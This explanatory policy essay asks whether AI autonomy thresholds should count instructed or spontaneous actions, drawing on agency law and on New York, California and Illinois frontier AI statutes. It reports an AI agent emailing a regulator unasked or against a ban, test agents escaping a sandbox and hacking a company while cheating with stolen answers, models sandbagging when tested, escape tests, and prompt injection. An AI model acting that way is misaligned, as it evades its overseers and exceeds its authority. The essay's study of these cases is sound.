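# Instructed and spontaneous action as criteria for AI autonomy thresholds

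## What an autonomy threshold is and why instructions matter to it

An autonomy threshold is a level of independent action by an AI system at which a rule imposes a duty, a restriction or a ban. The rule may be a statute, a licence condition or a company's own policy. The duty may range from registering with an authority to stopping work on the system. Microsoft, for example, rates a model as high in "advanced autonomy", a category in its safety policy, once the model can finish general tasks that would take a person several days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of Microsoft and eleven other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

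"Independent" is a difficult word because it can describe a system that works for days without supervision on a job somebody gave it, or a system that does something nobody told it to do. An instructed action is one that a person with authority over the system told it to carry out. A spontaneous action is one that nobody told it to carry out, whether or not it serves an assigned task. Plenty of conduct falls between an explicit order and no order at all, but the two extremes are enough to show why a rule-maker has to choose which meaning to use.

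### Agents, system prompts and simulated workplaces

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. On its own, a model can do little in the world, because somebody has to read its reply and act on it. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and running it in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a human turn between them. At each step, the model writes out an action, such as a search, a command or a message to send. Surrounding software, called scaffolding, carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes the next action.

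An agent's instructions usually come from the user's request and from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the request. The company that deploys the agent normally writes the system prompt, and users often never see it. The company might tell the model that it works in a firm's accounts department, may send email but not make payments, and should hit its quarterly targets whatever happens. This complicates any rule about unasked conduct, since an act that would surprise the user may follow directly from the system prompt.

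To find out what an agent does with such instructions, evaluators can simulate a company. They write a system prompt that gives the agent a job there, fill an inbox with invented emails and connect the agent to tools that look real but affect nothing outside the test machine. Then they assign a task, let the agent run and log every step. They repeat the test many times because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Evaluators may instruct the agent to do something harmful in one version, then give it the means to do the same thing in another without mentioning it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) outline a test of the second kind, in which developers make an AI believe that a new version is about to replace it, then watch whether it tries to escape. They add that such experiments should be run with extreme care and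 in a sandbox, a computer environment with no connection to the outside.

Evaluators learn little from testing an agent in an imitation firm if it would behave differently in a real one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary and applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. They can show that a test result carries over to real use by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The code also covers models that detect a test and underperform in it, which its glossary lists under deception.

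### Capability, propensity and deployed configuration

Suppose a model can run a week-long hacking campaign against a company if someone tells it to, but has never started one unasked. Whether it crosses an autonomy threshold depends on which of three things the threshold measures.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it. Evaluators therefore instruct the model to do a task, then try to get better results by rewording the prompt, adding tools and computing time, and even retraining the model. A half-hearted test would understate what a determined user could get out of it. The European Commission's code requires developers to test models with as much skill as the misusers they are worried about. The hacking model is far over any sensible capability threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies. Magic, a company that builds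 coding models, defines its self-replication threshold by what a model could do if "prompted to do so".

Propensity is how often a model does something, given the opportunity, in a stated set of circumstances. Evaluators measure it without telling the model to act. The hacking model has scored zero so far, so it would not meet a threshold based only on propensity. Thresholds of this type are less common. xAI, for example, accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

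The science of measuring propensities is also younger. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) puts this down to the lack of a proper formal model, and notes that most existing indicators simply average a bias or tendency over a set of tests. For capabilities, psychologists and AI researchers already have a model, which they borrow from the design of school examinations. In its simplest form the chance that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a question of difficulty $b$ is

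$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

so that more ability always helps. A propensity does not behave like that. An agent with too little appetite for risk never finishes the job, and one with too much wrecks something along the way. The new approach therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, $b_l$ and $b_u$, and a model does best when its own $\theta$ lies between them. The first set of scoring guides covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of holding forth on subjects one knows nothing about, which is some distance from anything a legislator would want to regulate.

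*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and uses system prompts to shift a model along each one, on a scale from −3 to +3. This matters for autonomy thresholds because, if a paragraph of instructions can shift a propensity, the propensity belongs to the model under a particular prompt, and a legal finding that "the model" rarely does something is incomplete unless it names the prompt.

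The third candidate is the deployed configuration, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards as actually used. The hacking model cannot hack anybody when it handles a shop's customer service with access only to the order database, but it can when it has a command line, an open network connection and no requirement to ask permission.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes this view the furthest. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It grades agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. Its running example holds the model, the tools and the request fixed and changes only how much the agent has to involve the user. A mediocre agent that runs calculations in the background can therefore rank higher than a brilliant one that must consult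 its user before every action.

The European Commission's code is less radical, listing tool access, computing power and the level of human oversight as sources of risk alongside capabilities and propensities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes a web edition of the code, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. It opens with recitals in which developers accept that they should also assess the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it.

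The obvious weakness of a threshold based on configuration is that configurations change. An engineer can delete an approval step in an afternoon without changing the model.

### Why proposals for tool AI need a test

Some reformers want to confine AI development to tools. They would let companies keep building systems that inform and assist people, but would prohibit or heavily burden the development of systems that act on their own. Such a rule needs a test to distinguish the two kinds of system, and the two best-developed proposals use rather different tests.

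In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as "independence of action". It is a spectrum, with passive systems that provide information at one end and agents that act with little outside input or oversight at the other.

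Under Aguirre's plan, the rules for a system's makers would depend on how the system is classified. If it were strong in all three properties, they would need a national authority to approve their safety and security plan before training, and they would face strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not they were at fault. If the same system were weak in autonomy, they would only have to register before training, though they would still have to provide the authorities with a safety case and independent audits before release. They could also claim a safe harbour, a legal exemption that returns them to ordinary fault-based liability.

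The wording of the test matters, and Aguirre's appendices are fairly exact about it. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to perform" them. It counts as passive only if its ability to act without direct human control is very limited "even under modest modification". The hacking model is strongly autonomous on this test, even though it has never begun a campaign by itself.

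Aguirre put the point more loosely in an interview that the podcast network TWiT wrote up, describing current systems as tools that largely "sit there until you ask them to do something". The hacking model is a tool by that description. The appendices are the better guide to the proposal, and a footnote suggests that Aguirre drew the line where it is because a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous may be hard to build.

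Bengio and colleagues write about agency instead of autonomy. They define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. In their account, the degree of agency depends on three things: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to the system), and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed.

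They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no lasting goals and would only estimate the probability of an answer, given a question and some context.

Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that a user could build an agent from it, even though it has no goals of its own, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out each answer. They propose a guardrail, in which a copy of the system estimates the risk of harm from each question or answer and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. They also concede that technical measures will not be enough without legislation. To a legislator, Scientist AI, which its designers offer as the safe option, would look harmless under a rule about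 what a system does without being asked, but might look much less so under a rule about what people can make of it.

Neither definition depends on who chose the goal. Aguirre's test depends on how far a system can get without human oversight, and for Bengio and colleagues a goal can come from the text a user types in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, so even an agent at the top of its scale, whose user only observes, starts work because somebody asked. A system can rank high on any of these three accounts while doing exactly what it was told.

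### Unasked, on request, or both

Anyone drafting an autonomy threshold has to decide whether the law should count only what a model does without being asked, only what it can do when instructed, or both. The first rule would not cover the hacking model, but either of the others would.

Companies have already faced this problem. METR quotes two nearby categories from a list in OpenAI's safety policy. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" includes a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and commit serious crimes, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", so it clearly covers both instructed and spontaneous action. "Long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack "without being directed by a human", which could mean either without supervision along the way or without an order in the first place. Legislators have had similar trouble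 with their wording.

Two worries lie behind the choice of criterion. One is that an agent may do something no human chose, such as breaking into a network nobody told it to touch, and perhaps no person even knew there was a decision to make. The other is that an agent that never strays from its instructions will follow a criminal's as faithfully as anyone else's. Aguirre counts this among the risks of tool AI itself, since it would give a very broad range of people access to highly capable and loyal systems. Which worry should carry more weight in law is disputed.

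Anyone drafting a threshold has to decide what counts as an instruction. Someone who tells an agent to get into a rival's network has clearly asked for a hack, but it is harder to say whether they also asked for the forged email the agent sends to the rival's finance director along the way.

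## Grades of instruction, from an explicit order to a forbidden act

The forged email is hard to classify as instructed or spontaneous because the person gave an order but did not ask for the email. Much of what agents do is hard to classify for the same reason. A user who asks for a market report has not asked for each of the forty web searches behind it, yet it would be odd to call the searches spontaneous. Five grades, based on how closely somebody's instructions bear on the act, describe these cases better than two categories.

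Suppose a manufacturing company uses an agent as an accounts assistant, with a basic instruction to match suppliers' invoices with payments every month. One month the assistant finds eleven payments to a supplier that has never delivered anything, all into a bank account in the finance director's name. It emails the invoices and bank records to the financial regulator. The assistant sends the same email in every row of this table, and only one line of the system prompt differs.

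| Grade | How the instructions bear on the act | Line added to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered act | Somebody ordered the act itself | "Email any evidence of fraud to the regulator." |
| Ordered goal | Somebody ordered a result and left the means open | "Make sure somebody deals with any fraud you find." |
| General licence | Somebody told the system to take the initiative, without naming a result | "Act on important matters without waiting for approval." |
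| No instruction | Nothing anybody told the system bears on the act | None |
| Forbidden act | Somebody ruled the act out | "Do not send anything outside the company." |

Even under the ordered act, the assistant has to judge whether eleven odd payments amount to evidence of fraud. Under the ordered goal, the company wanted somebody to deal with the fraud, but its directors may have expected only a private conversation with the auditors. Under the general licence, the company chose neither the result nor the means. Evaluators have put similar licences into the system prompts of real tests, so an AI that reportedly acted "on its own" may have been encouraged to act.

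*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability from the think tank Interface, grades agents partly by who decides when the agent acts and who decides how it does the task. A person who orders an agent to achieve a goal lets it decide how, and a person who gives it general permission to act also lets it decide when.

Nobody asked for the email in either of the last two rows, but the forbidden act is much stronger evidence about the model because it sent the email despite a clear instruction not to. Instructions can also overlap. If the system prompt contained both the general licence and the ban on outside messages, the sensible reading is that the ban takes precedence because it is more specific.

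A law that classes every act as either instructed or spontaneous has to draw a line somewhere on this scale. If only an ordered act counts as instructed, the email is spontaneous under four of the five prompts. If an ordered goal also counts, the number falls to three. If a general licence counts as well, it falls to two, though the email does the same good or harm in every case.

Whether an act was spontaneous is also separate from whether it was allowed. The authorised scope of a task is the set of targets, means and limits that the person assigning it has permitted, expressly or by clear implication. An unsanctioned action is one outside that scope. The assistant's instructions don't cover opening last year's ledger or sending it to a newspaper, but opening it is plainly within the task's scope and sending it to a newspaper is plainly outside.

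### The assigned task and the source of the instruction

Two acts of the same grade can differ in whether they serve the assigned task. Suppose that, with no line added to its prompt, the assistant emails a supplier to ask for a missing invoice. Nobody told it to, but it needs the invoice to match a payment, so it is showing initiative within its job. The email to the regulator does not help it match invoices, so there the assistant has taken up a different job.

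A forbidden act can also serve the assigned task. If the company has barred the assistant from the payroll system and the missing payment is there, getting into payroll may be the quickest way to finish the month's work. A rule aimed only at agents that pursue their own goals would not cover this act.

The source of an instruction matters too. The source may be the developer that built the model, the operator (the company that deploys the agent), the user, another agent, or text that an outsider has planted in a document.

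Operators and users sometimes give contradictory instructions. If the system prompt bans outside email and a clerk asks the agent to email the records to the regulator, the clerk has ordered an act that the company has forbidden. Developers can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the sources of instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes "instruction hierarchies", which train models to give some inputs, such as system prompts, priority over others, such as users' messages and the output of tools. Under that ranking, the company's ban overrides the clerk's request, so the email is a forbidden act.

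The developer's influence is hard to classify because it comes mostly through training, and the developer may have written nothing in the prompt. If the developer wrote down a rule and trained the model to follow it, it seems fair to call the rule an instruction. A habit that training produced by accident is not an instruction, because nobody told the model to do it.

Suppose a company tells a supervising agent only to close the month's books, and the supervisor tells the accounts assistant to email the regulator. The assistant has received an order, but no human asked for the email. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent, could already create further agents to help it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only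 with authority to do so. It would be sensible to treat instructions between AI agents the same way, so that one agent's order to another carries no more authority than a human gave the first. Otherwise a company could make any spontaneous act count as instructed by adding a second agent to give the order.

Planted text looks like an instruction but has no authority. A fraudster might tell the assistant to forward all its records to an outside address by hiding a sentence in the notes field of an invoice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They found that hidden instructions in an incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it.

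*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trickier case. An agent that handles complaints follows a "poisoned instruction" and, while staying within its configured permissions, pays a refund to somebody with no right to one and closes a file that should have stayed open. Nobody with authority asked for the refund, so it counts as spontaneous under the definition used here. But it is poor evidence of what the model would do if left alone. It mostly shows that the model is easy to fool, which a regulator would want to record separately from a tendency to act wrongly without being prompted.

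### Authority in the law of human agents

Courts have dealt with loosely worded instructions for centuries. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and much legal doctrine is about which acts the principal has authorised.

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, human agents have actual authority to take an action if, when they take it, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants them to. Section 2.02 covers acts that the principal's words designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Authority to do what the principal expressly directed is called express authority, and the rest is called implied authority. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, a set of teaching materials, somebody hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's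 behalf, but not a games console.

Implied authority deals with much the same problem as the ordered goal. In an opinion available on the legal database NMOneSource, a New Mexico court held that a servant told to achieve a result, but not how to achieve it, may do anything that people would fairly regard as incidental to the work. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this with the familiar difficulty in computer science that programmers can rarely write down everything they want a system to do and avoid.

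In their example, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight, for no more than $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. If the postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95, the agent may reasonably choose the courier. If the agent spends $150, the extra $50 exceeds the agent's authority, and the agent may have to pay it.

For the accounts assistant, the question would be whether a reasonable bookkeeper, told to make sure somebody deals with any fraud, would think the company wanted the regulator to hear about it first. The bookkeeper probably wouldn't think so if the board was honest and easy to reach, but might well if every director was on the supplier's payroll. Kolt points out that the law sometimes requires a human agent to go back to the principal and ask, and the assistant could have done that too.

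Two other kinds of authority are less useful here. Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, protects outsiders by sometimes binding a principal that never gave authority but whose conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe it had. The regulator might well assume that an email from the company's accounts department was authorized, but that doesn't affect what the company told the assistant to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also mentions agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances without the principal's consent, so the law does not treat every unrequested act as a wrong.

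### Frolics and detours

Courts use a separate test, scope of employment, to decide when an employer must pay for harm that an employee does to others. In *Turberville v Stampe* (1697), a servant lit a fire that spread and damaged a neighbour's house. The servant had ignored his master's instructions on how to light fires properly. Chief Justice Holt nevertheless treated the master as liable for a fire lit in the ordinary course of farming, even without an express command.

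The best-known case is *Joel v Morison* (1834). Morison's servant was supposed to drive a cart between Finchley and Burton Crescent Mews, but went out of his way to visit a friend and knocked Joel down in Bishopsgate. Baron Parke held that a master is liable if a servant strays from the route while on the master's business, even against implied commands, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". Morison lost the case. Lawyers now call a minor departure a detour and a major one a frolic.

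In *Mitchell v Crassweller* (1853), a driver had finished the day's deliveries and collected the key to the stable. Instead of putting the horse away, he took the cart out again for his own purposes, and his employers were not liable. Much depends on how far an employee departs from his duties. A California Supreme Court opinion archived on SCOCAL leaves the question to the jury unless the departure is so slight or so marked that only one answer is reasonable.

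The modern American test, in section 7.07 of the Restatement, depends more on purpose. An act falls outside the scope of employment when it occurs in "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, an Arizona court applied much the same test to an employee who drove negligently on a work trip. The court asked whether the employee's conduct furthered the employer's purposes and whether the employer had a right to control it.

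Courts therefore treat authority and purpose separately, and drafters of AI rules would benefit from doing the same. A servant who takes a forbidden route to make a delivery is still at work despite breaking an instruction, while one who takes the cart to see a friend is not at work but may have broken no express instruction. The five grades cover instructions, and the question about the assigned task roughly covers purpose.

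If a human bookkeeper had emailed the regulator, a court applying section 7.07 would have to find out what the bookkeeper intended, because the email would be the same whatever the motive. A bookkeeper who hoped to rid the company of a crooked finance director at least meant to serve the employer, but one who wanted revenge for a missed promotion may not have.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

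The idea of a frolic is hard to apply to software. Margaret Jane Radin, a legal scholar, wrote in 2000 that a computer would not embark on a frolic of its own outside science fiction. Kolt quotes the remark and adds that it predates recent advances in AI agents. Radin still had a point, because the familiar marks of a frolic, such as private errands and private profit, are mostly missing when an agent goes wrong.

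Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to rescue the doctrine by replacing intent with evidence from logs. A court would classify the harmful step, instead of the whole incident, by asking four questions:

1. Did the log contain an overall objective set by a human?
2. Did a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
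4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders?

If the chain in the second question holds, the agent has used an unauthorised means to an authorised end. One agent did this when it committed its user to an expensive sponsorship while trying to get him a speaking slot. If there is no chain, or the agent has adopted a new final aim, Yao calls the act a frolic. The accounts assistant would come close to a frolic if its prompt contained only the basic instruction, because its human objective was to match invoices and reporting the finance director does not serve that objective.

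The test is practical, but it relies heavily on how an agent describes its own work. If the assistant writes that it cannot close the books honestly without reporting the fraud, the log then contains a chain of sorts from the assigned task to the report. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Courts have the same problem with employees' explanations, but they can cross-examine an employee.

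A test that depends on what an agent believed is similarly hard to apply to AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that authority is absent if the agent "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed" that the principal had granted it. Kolt describes finding out what an AI agent "knows" as an open scientific question. A court can still judge what the agent could reasonably have believed by asking what a competent person with the same prompt and documents would have understood.

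Software also differs from an agent under the Restatement in some formal ways. An agent must consent to the role, and software does not consent. An agent must also be a person, organisation, government or other body that can hold rights and incur obligations. A legislature could use the Restatement's tests for authority without giving software any of these attributes.

Penalties matter more in practice. Human agents have a reason to read vague instructions carefully, because they may have to pay for a wrong guess. The courier example works partly because someone might have to pay $50. An AI agent has no money or job of its own to lose. Kolt considers building such motives into software, but warns that an agent that valued its own resources could have conflicts of interest with its user. Operators should therefore give an AI agent more explicit instructions than they would give a bookkeeper,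 especially when one badly worded prompt may govern thousands of copies of the assistant.

### Records that establish the grade

The email to the regulator is the same in all five rows, so nobody could work out the grade from it alone. Investigators would need the system prompt in use that day to see whether the company had allowed, forbidden or never mentioned such messages. They would also need the user's requests, any messages from other agents, and the documents the assistant had read, in case any contained planted text.

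Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete records of the inputs and outputs of both the model and the software around it. Their list includes the model's written reasoning, each tool call, timestamps and the exact version of the system. They also want developers to keep change logs, which would help an investigator who suspected somebody had edited the prompt after the incident. Public notices about the Copilot flaw contained too little of this information to explain how and why the system had complied with the hidden instructions.

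Permission to use an email account is not permission to send every possible email, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes too far when it treats an agent's configured permissions as the technical form of its authority. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of the law of trust and delegation whom Kolt quotes, observed that people with delegated power can generally use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Most office workers, for example, could write to a regulator without their employer's authorisation. A missing permission is better evidence of what was authorised. If the company had blocked outside email and the assistant found a way round the block, it would be hard to argue that anybody had authorised the message.

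Developers also have to keep records long enough for somebody to ask for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A regulator could easily take more than 30 days to open an investigation. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store everything for an initial period, which they can extend if an investigation requires it, and keep records longer in riskier settings, such as when agents help people make financial decisions.

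Some instructions are never logged, for example when a manager tells an engineer over lunch to let the assistant report whatever it finds. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority, so that outsiders can establish when, how and under what conditions somebody authorised an agent to act. Yao would require tamper-evident records and let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if the records were missing or self-serving. A threshold that counted only spontaneous acts would need safeguards like these, because a developer could otherwise escape it by fabricating an order afterwards.

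## How laws and bills treat action nobody requested

Very few legal texts on AI contain rules that depend on whether somebody requested an action. New York's legislature passed one in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The incidents it required developers to report included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". New York has since replaced that wording with California's, which depends more on whether a human was supervising.

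### The "request of a user" clause

The clause appears in the version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed. The act applied to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one very large "frontier" model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. They had to report any "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it.

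A known case of critical harm always counted. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer's model also had to have caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a serious crime that the model carried out with "no meaningful human intervention". Four other kinds of incident could count even if they hurt nobody:

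- autonomous behaviour that no user had requested
- theft, escape or malicious use of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does
- critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorised use of the model

A developer had to report such an incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The clause needed some such limit, since even a chatbot that adds an unwanted joke to a recipe is doing something the user didn't request. But the limit also excluded more consequential actions, such as the accounts assistant's unrequested email to the regulator, which is hardly evidence that critical harm has become more likely. The Act also left open what the risk had to increase from. A developer that already considered its model dangerous could have argued that a bad incident confirmed its existing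 estimate of the risk and didn't show an increase.

The Act defined fourteen terms, including "person" and "trade secret", but not "user", "request" or "autonomously". If "user" meant only the person typing requests, an email sent on the company's instructions in the system prompt would have counted as unrequested, so the sensible reading is that "user" included the company too.

The clause was harder to apply to evaluations, because often the only people involved were the developer's own engineers. If the engineers counted as users, the clause worked much as it did elsewhere. If they did not, then read literally, everything the model did in a test was unrequested, including an attack the engineers had ordered. A developer might have preferred a third reading, in which the clause applied only when there was a user and so did not cover evaluations at all. The duty to report had no exception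 for models still in testing, so the choice of reading could have determined whether the state learned of an incident before a model's release.

The clause was also vague about whether a request covers the means an AI agent uses to carry it out. If a user asks an agent to get into a rival's network and the agent forges an email to the finance director, a court could treat the forgery as part of the request, much as it would find that a human agent had implied authority. It could equally hold that the user requested only the break-in.

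The clause did not cover crimes that a user requested. The hypothetical model that runs week-long hacking campaigns on command, but never starts one, would not have met it, however little help the model needed. Under other parts of the Act, a criminal's campaign might have been an "unauthorized use" if it broke the developer's terms, though the Act did not define that phrase either. A campaign that did a billion dollars of damage without meaningful human intervention would have been critical harm, whoever ordered it.

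Under the Act, a model's conduct counted as a serious crime if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This avoided the need to establish what the model intended, which was one of the main difficulties in applying the law of employees to software. An earlier New York State Senate print had the same request clause but defined this kind of critical harm more broadly, as conduct with "limited human intervention". Under the final wording, a small but meaningful intervention by a person could take the crime outside the definition.

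New York's legislature used both capability and unrequested behaviour as criteria in the Act. Before release, developers had to describe how they tested whether somebody could misuse or modify the model, and whether it could evade the control of its developer or user, which are mostly questions of capability. After release, unrequested behaviour helped determine what developers had to report.

### Eight days in March 2026

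Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators then won back some stronger provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was objecting to the whole bill, so the request clause may just have been removed along with the text around it.

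The clause may have been in force for about a week in March 2026. The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. The amendment postponed that date to 1 January 2027, but Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The second chamber had passed the amendment on 11 March, so the clause would never have taken effect if she had signed within a week.

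It therefore seems to have been law for eight days, too short a time to learn anything about how the clause would have worked. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, an entry in a database of technology rules, records that the Act came into force on 19 March. A note in the New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), an official copy of one section of the Act, gives the same date, but the Senate published the note in December, so it could only have been giving the scheduled date.

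The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) replaces the whole original article with a new one, effective 1 January 2027, and neither version applies before that date.

The new article replaces "safety incident" with "critical safety incident". The new definition drops unrequested behaviour, failure of controls and unauthorised use. It still covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if the access results in death or bodily injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

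The amendment did add some duties that relate to unrequested action. Every three months, large developers must send a new state office a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Their published safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, so it could conceivably restore something like the request clause by regulation.

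### California's test of human oversight

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It centers on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carrying out a cyberattack or doing anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

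The part about crimes depends on what humans do during the act, not on who had the idea. If a criminal tells the hacking model to attack a bank and then takes no further part, the attack qualifies. It would also qualify if the model had started the attack by itself, which is the only one of the two cases that New York's original request clause covered.

Close supervision produces the opposite result. If a criminal approves every step of the attack on the bank, there is plenty of human oversight, so the attack falls outside this part of the definition, even though the damage may be the same. If nobody ordered the attack but an employee watched it and chose not to stop it, New York's clause could have applied while California's test might not, though neither test is simply broader than the other.

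California's definition of evading control also does not depend on who requested the action. It refers to the control of the "developer or user", so it could apply when a model escapes its developer's control because a user told it to.

The oversight test matters mainly before anything goes wrong. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The hacking model would be a concern under this provision even if nobody had ever used it for a crime. The test matters less after an event, because a developer has to report the model's crime on this ground only if the catastrophic harm has happened. Loss of control is reportable separately, but only if it causes death or bodily injury.

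Illinois followed California when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. It takes effect on the same day as New York's new article. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions closely follow those of the other two states. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days, with less time for some urgent cases.

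### Deception that a test was designed to elicit

Under SB 53, only one kind of critical safety incident is reportable before it has hurt anybody. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". New York's new article repeats the provision.

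Leaving out evaluations makes sense because a developer that had to file an incident report every time a test detected deception would have an incentive to run fewer or easier tests.

The exception covers deception that a test is designed to elicit, whether the model is instructed to deceive or does so spontaneously. Engineers might order a model to lie to find out how well it can. They might also give it a reason to lie, as in the replacement test that Bengio and colleagues outlined, and see what it does. Both tests are exempt, although a lie in the second would be spontaneous. If the same model lied to hide a disabled monitor during ordinary coding work, its developer might have to report the lie, because no test was designed to elicit it.

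The public may still learn the results of the exempt tests, because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. But a summary written for a launch is a poor substitute for a report within 72 hours.

The provision is also narrow because it covers only deception of the developer. A model that deceives its user or an outside evaluator is not covered unless it is also deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls. An agent that hides an unauthorised payment from the shop using it would therefore not be covered, even if it had clearly acted on its own.

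### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently without any human telling them to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. They read all three states' laws as defining a critical safety incident the same way.

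Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena rule out those three because nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited. They then examine each element of the fourth, the deception provision.

Arnold and Llerena find it unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. They could also be seen as using every available means to solve the problem, and public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide their actions. It is easier to argue that the evaluation exception did not apply. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skills on a set task, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

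Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The ability to hack autonomously may make a model more dangerous, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability do the same. An attack that did limited financial damage is also far less serious than one that kills more than 50 people. Because there is doubt at every stage, they conclude that reporting was "arguably" not mandatory.

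Arnold and Llerena's conclusion is cautious, and a regulator with the full logs might reach a different one. Their stronger, more general objection is that the duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive or what an incident implies about catastrophic risk, which developers may not know until they investigate. They would prefer a trigger based on how much the government and the public would learn from an incident.

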